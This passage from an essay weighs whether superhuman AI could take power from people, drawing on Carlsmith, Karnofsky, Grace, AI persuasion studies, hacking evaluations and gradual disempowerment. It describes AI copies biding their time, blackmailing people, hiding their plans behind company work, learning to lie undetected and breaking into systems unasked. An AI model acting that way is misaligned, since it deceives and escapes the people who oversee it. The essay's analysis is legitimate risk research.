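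Games also magnify small advantages. A player whose moves are each only slightly better will win nearly every long game, because the advantages accumulate. The same might be true of other contests, such as trading in financial markets. Diagnosis isn't this kind of contest. If experts are right about 90% of cases and the available tests contain only enough information to get 95% right, even a perfect mind can at most halve the errors.

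How much better than people a system can become therefore depends partly on the task. A careful child can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no machine can be superhuman at it. In chess, machines have become far better than the best human players. There is some room to forecast the weather better than people do, but small errors in the initial measurements grow until a detailed forecast becomes worthless after a couple of weeks.

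Even a Go program that is superhuman against ordinary opponents can lose to someone who knows its weakness. In 2023, Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against one of the best programs. He slowly surrounded a large group of its stones, which most human players would have noticed. Another program had found this weakness, and Pelrine had learned to exploit it.

"Diminishing returns to intelligence" can mean that a task like diagnosis leaves limited room to do better than people, or that making a system more intelligent gets harder as it improves. Kelly reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, one of the best-known believers in rapid AI progress, told him that each further level of ability requires exponentially more complexity. If so, exponentially growing investment would produce only steady progress. *From AGI to ASI* cites research by Bloom and colleagues on a similar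 pattern in computing, where keeping up the pace of chip improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But the paper argues that AI researchers would be much easier to multiply than human ones. If useful computation keeps growing tenfold a year, as the paper estimates, a developer could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about fifteen months. They would still have to share a limited number of laboratories and chip factories.

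Yudkowsky and Soares point to evidence in the other direction. Human brains are broadly similar to those of chimpanzees but three to four times larger, and only humans build cities and rockets, so a modest difference in brains evidently made an enormous difference in results. However, much of that difference comes from knowledge that people accumulated over thousands of years, and a person who grew up alone would not build rockets. The comparison is also weak evidence about what would happen above human level, because a species that already accumulates knowledge may gain less from a further increase in brain size than its ancestors gained from the first.

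Researchers could test for general superiority by checking whether an AI system still does better with human help than alone. *From AGI to ASI* considers a definition of superintelligence under which a system working alone does as well as the same system working with a large group of people, but rejects it because it might be too strict. Used as a test, the definition would let researchers measure how abilities combine in real work instead of assuming a rule for combining them. Chess programs now pass this test, although for some years after they overtook the champions, a person and a program together could still beat a program alone. The face-matching software that Phillips and colleagues studied failed it, since the software did better when combined with a forensic examiner.

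## Would such superiority be enough to take power from people?

Chess programs are far better at chess than any person, but they have no control over who may enter a tournament or who gets the prize money. Ability at a task is different from power, which is how much of the world a system controls. An AI system could be better than people at nearly all cognitive work and still have little power, for example if it ran on an isolated computer and only answered geologists' questions.

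To take power against people's wishes, a system would also need:

- goals that conflict with people's, whether they arose in training or someone gave them to it
- an opportunity to act on those goals before anyone stops it
- resources, such as money, computers, weapons or human allies

People could also gradually hand over power because AI does their work more cheaply or makes decisions faster. This could happen even if the AI systems weren't trying to gain power.

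### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the probability that AI systems will take power against people's wishes by 2070. He considers systems that can make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from having power, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy, hacking and persuasion. His argument has six premises, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so he can multiply them:

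| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
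| This grows until nearly all people have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically worsens humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 5.1% |

Only the first premise is about ability. Setting it to 100% raises the total from 5.1% to 7.9%. By these figures, a catastrophe of this kind would be unlikely even if such systems existed. The true effect would be somewhat larger, because systems that arrived early would have more time to cause a catastrophe before 2070.

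Carlsmith thought people would more likely than not keep control even after a trillion dollars of damage. He compared that amount to about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than everyone losing control.

The numbers are very uncertain. If the third and fifth premises each had a probability of 80% instead of 40%, the total would be 21%. Carlsmith's low and high estimates produce totals from about 1% to 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his main estimate to more than 10%. He also warns that people hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the result. AI could also cause a catastrophe even if some of the premises are false.

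The premises about power-seeking assume that money, computers and influence help with almost any goal, so a system might try to get them even if nobody had given it a goal that sounds dangerous. Katja Grace disputes this in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She points out that power would help her find romance too, but taking over the world would take too much effort to be worth considering as a way to find it. Whether a takeover would be worthwhile for an AI system depends on how easily the system could succeed and whether it cares about the distant future. The premises about goals and ability therefore aren't independent, because greater ability makes more goals worth pursuing by force.

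### The case that superiority would be enough

Some abilities matter more for power than others. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom focuses on those that could help a system acquire the rest. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* lists them as improving AI, hacking, manipulating people, making money, planning and developing weapons.

A system that was superhuman only at hacking could steal money, use it to rent computers, and train a better version of itself on them. One that was superhuman only at strategy could work out which other ability it most needed and how to get it. A system with a lead in one ability might therefore gain a lead in all the others.

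But each of these exchanges can fail. Banks freeze stolen money. Whether hacking works depends on how good the defences are at the time, and those defences may also use AI. Carlsmith adds that making more chips would take time and require factories that cost billions of dollars.

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation for which Carlsmith wrote his report, thinks that AI could defeat humanity even without being superior to individual people, because there could be so many copies. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computers used for training could then run the system for

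10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years

That is enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year each, equal to around 6% of the world's working-age population of 5 billion. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on each computer.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each copy took ten times as much computation, there would be only 30 million copies. However, Dario Amodei's more recent figures in *The Adolescence of Technology* are similar. He expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances at 10 to 100 times human speed. Three million instances could do as much thinking as 30 to 300 million people, although they might often have to wait for the physical world.

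People could switch off the computers if they noticed a revolt, but Karnofsky replies that the copies could wait until they were ready. Meanwhile, they could pay or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or appear to be doing a company's work while using its computers for their own plans. If people had already put AI in charge of robots and weapons, the copies would need even less help.

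The weak point in Karnofsky's argument is the assumption that the copies would act together against people. He stipulates this because he wants to show what would happen if they did. If half of the copies remained loyal, people would have a large force on their side. His argument shows that AI systems wouldn't have to be superior to people to defeat them, but it doesn't show that they would try.

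### People with tools and organizations

Grace argues that human power comes mostly from cooperation and accumulated knowledge, so comparing AI with an individual person is the wrong test. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the century's most brilliant mathematicians. An AI system somewhat more intelligent than von Neumann therefore shouldn't be expected to invent better weapons than a whole country can. Carlsmith likewise notes that outperforming the best individual workers doesn't mean outperforming the best organizations.

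People also have tools, including AI. A system that makes pictures by itself would be far faster than an illustrator from 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one from 2022 with an image generator. Grace expects autonomous systems to keep an advantage where events move too fast for a person to consult a tool. In a large research project, consulting a tool takes little time compared with the project as a whole.

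AI systems might also lack other sources of power. They can't vote or own property, and the money they earn goes to their owners. Employers may prefer a less capable worker whom they can trust. Grace also doubts that intelligence brings much power even among people. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than those of average IQ, which doesn't put them in charge. This income gap is weak evidence about a system far more capable than any person, though Grace replies that the range of human ability is very wide in fields such as chess.

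The difference between capability and power is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think talk of "intelligence" and "superintelligence" has led people to confuse the two. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they use the distinction to reject the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour unnecessary. They expect people and organizations to stay in control, and more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. Even if people can't be sure what a system's goals are, they can control it by, for instance, auditing and monitoring it, building in automatic shut-offs, and giving it only the access its task requires. An AI accountant that can read a company's books but not make payments can't steal the money, however well it could plan the theft.

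The replies to Grace mostly deny that people's advantages would last. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that existing work already answers her objections or that they no longer apply if the argument is changed slightly. Her point about cooperation is one example, since AI systems can also form organizations, and Grace herself guesses that they would be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing what society knows. A reader commenting on her article argues similarly that if an AI system is better than a person, it should still be better when both have the same tool. This eventually happened in chess, where human partners stopped being useful.

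How long people's advantages last may depend on how quickly AI improves. A comment on *The Problem*, an essay about AI takeover, argues that the situation would be very different if roughly human-level systems had existed for years before vastly superhuman ones arrived. People could use the earlier systems to find security holes and monitor the newer ones. This would help only if the earlier systems were trustworthy, but many of them might share the same faults.

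Grace also applies the argument about AI takeover to corporations. They pursue goals, can do far more than any individual, and don't want exactly what the public wants, but people don't usually expect them to take over the world. The best reply to this comparison is that corporations are made up of people, who can refuse orders, quit or report crimes, and an organization of AI systems wouldn't have that safeguard.

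Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability and power are different, but capability can lead to power because people give useful systems more access. An AI accountant, for example, would save more time if it could also make payments. Limits on access would therefore have to hold even when removing them was profitable.

### Superhuman persuasion

Carlsmith's argument requires superiority only at some tasks that bring power, so even a very uneven system could be dangerous. Persuasion is the best-studied of these tasks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), with 18,978 text conversations in all.

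In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a person or a model that argued for the position, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. The table shows how far people moved opinions, in points compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them:

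| Human persuaders | People's effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. Experienced negotiators or politicians might do better, but these results are strong evidence that AI is superhuman at persuading strangers by text. Some of the models were as old as ChatGPT-4o, so this ability doesn't depend on general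 superiority.

The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from speed and volume. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model produced 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of people and models, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were wrong. Part of the AI's lead may come from the rules of the experiment, which stopped people from pasting in prepared arguments.

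In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers whose company had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, but giving a few pence to a children's charity is only a mild test of that prediction.

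When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

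A lasting shift of 1.9 points could decide a close election if it carried over to votes. But a campaign would have to get huge numbers of voters to chat with a model for a quarter of an hour, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt this would be easy outside a paid survey. They also point out that the power might go to the campaigns and governments with the best models, or to the companies that decide what those models argue for. Most people could lose influence this way even if no AI system had goals of its own.

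### Breaking into networks

An AI system can take control of machines by hacking them, without persuading anyone. AISI tests this ability with a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to break into and take over completely. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

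AISI reported in May that a newer version of the same model completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. If all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" were equally hard, a small gain in reliability at each step, from about 96.3% to 98.4%, would be enough to double the number of successful attacks.

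Hacking is also one of the tasks where a single success can be enough, so the unreliability that makes models hard to use for many jobs matters much less.

These networks were easier targets than a bank or power company would be. According to The Decoder, they had no active defenders or security software, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. AISI says comparable real attacks take human experts hours, days or weeks, but the reported results include no human scores, so they can't show whether the model is superhuman at this task.

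In several incidents in 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to attack, so a system doesn't have to be generally superior to cause serious, unintended harm. Carlsmith calls such events "warning shots" and thinks they could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. But he doubts warnings would be enough. If developers penalize a system for lying, it may learn to lie only when they won't detect it. More capable systems would also be better at hiding their intentions, and some developers might carry on despite the danger.

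Causing a disaster is easier than holding power. To rule, a system would have to keep power stations running, replace broken chips and respond to people's attempts to regain control, often in situations it had never encountered. Its weakest abilities could cause it to lose control. A system with uneven abilities is therefore more likely to wreck institutions, or to help a small group of people seize power, than to govern by itself.

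### Handing over power gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose power without an attack or a sudden jump in AI's abilities. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work. A government that depends on taxes from workers has good reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from AI companies' profits, it would have less reason to care what the public wanted.

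AI could take power from people without being better than them. Suppose an AI system does only 90% as much useful work as an employee but costs a fifth as much. The employer then pays about 78% less for the same amount of work. Competitors would have to follow or charge higher prices, and they might have to stop checking the AI's decisions if the checks slowed them down. As wages fell, people would lose influence both as workers and as customers, even though no single company was trying to disempower them. Companies that had grown rich from AI could use their money to lobby against laws that might reverse the process.

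Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people might live comfortably on benefits or investments but would no longer have much say in what the economy produces. In "absolute disempowerment", they couldn't afford basic needs, perhaps because AI companies had outbid them for land and energy. In either case, if the change were permanent, people would have lost the ability to decide what happens to their societies.

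Gradual disempowerment requires AI to be broadly capable, though not superior to people. Kulveit and colleagues describe AI that can compete with people in almost all of society's functions, including companionship and government. If a fifth of essential jobs were still beyond AI, the people doing them could strike, and employers would have to pay them well. Uneven abilities in AI may therefore protect people better from gradual disempowerment than from hacking, where a single strong ability can do a lot of damage.

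*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. The assumption is questionable because people who lose their wages buy less, which could leave companies with less money to spend on AI. People could also vote to tax AI more or limit its use while they still had the power. Kulveit and colleagues reply in part that companies could increasingly do business with each other and with AI systems instead of with consumers. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

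The controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend might not help much either, since in this scenario people choose to loosen them to save money. So far, though, the scenario is mostly an argument about incentives. According to Kulveit and colleagues, workers' share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century, even though machines took over much of the work on farms and in factories. A steep, lasting fall in that share would be one of the clearest signs that AI was different from earlier machines.
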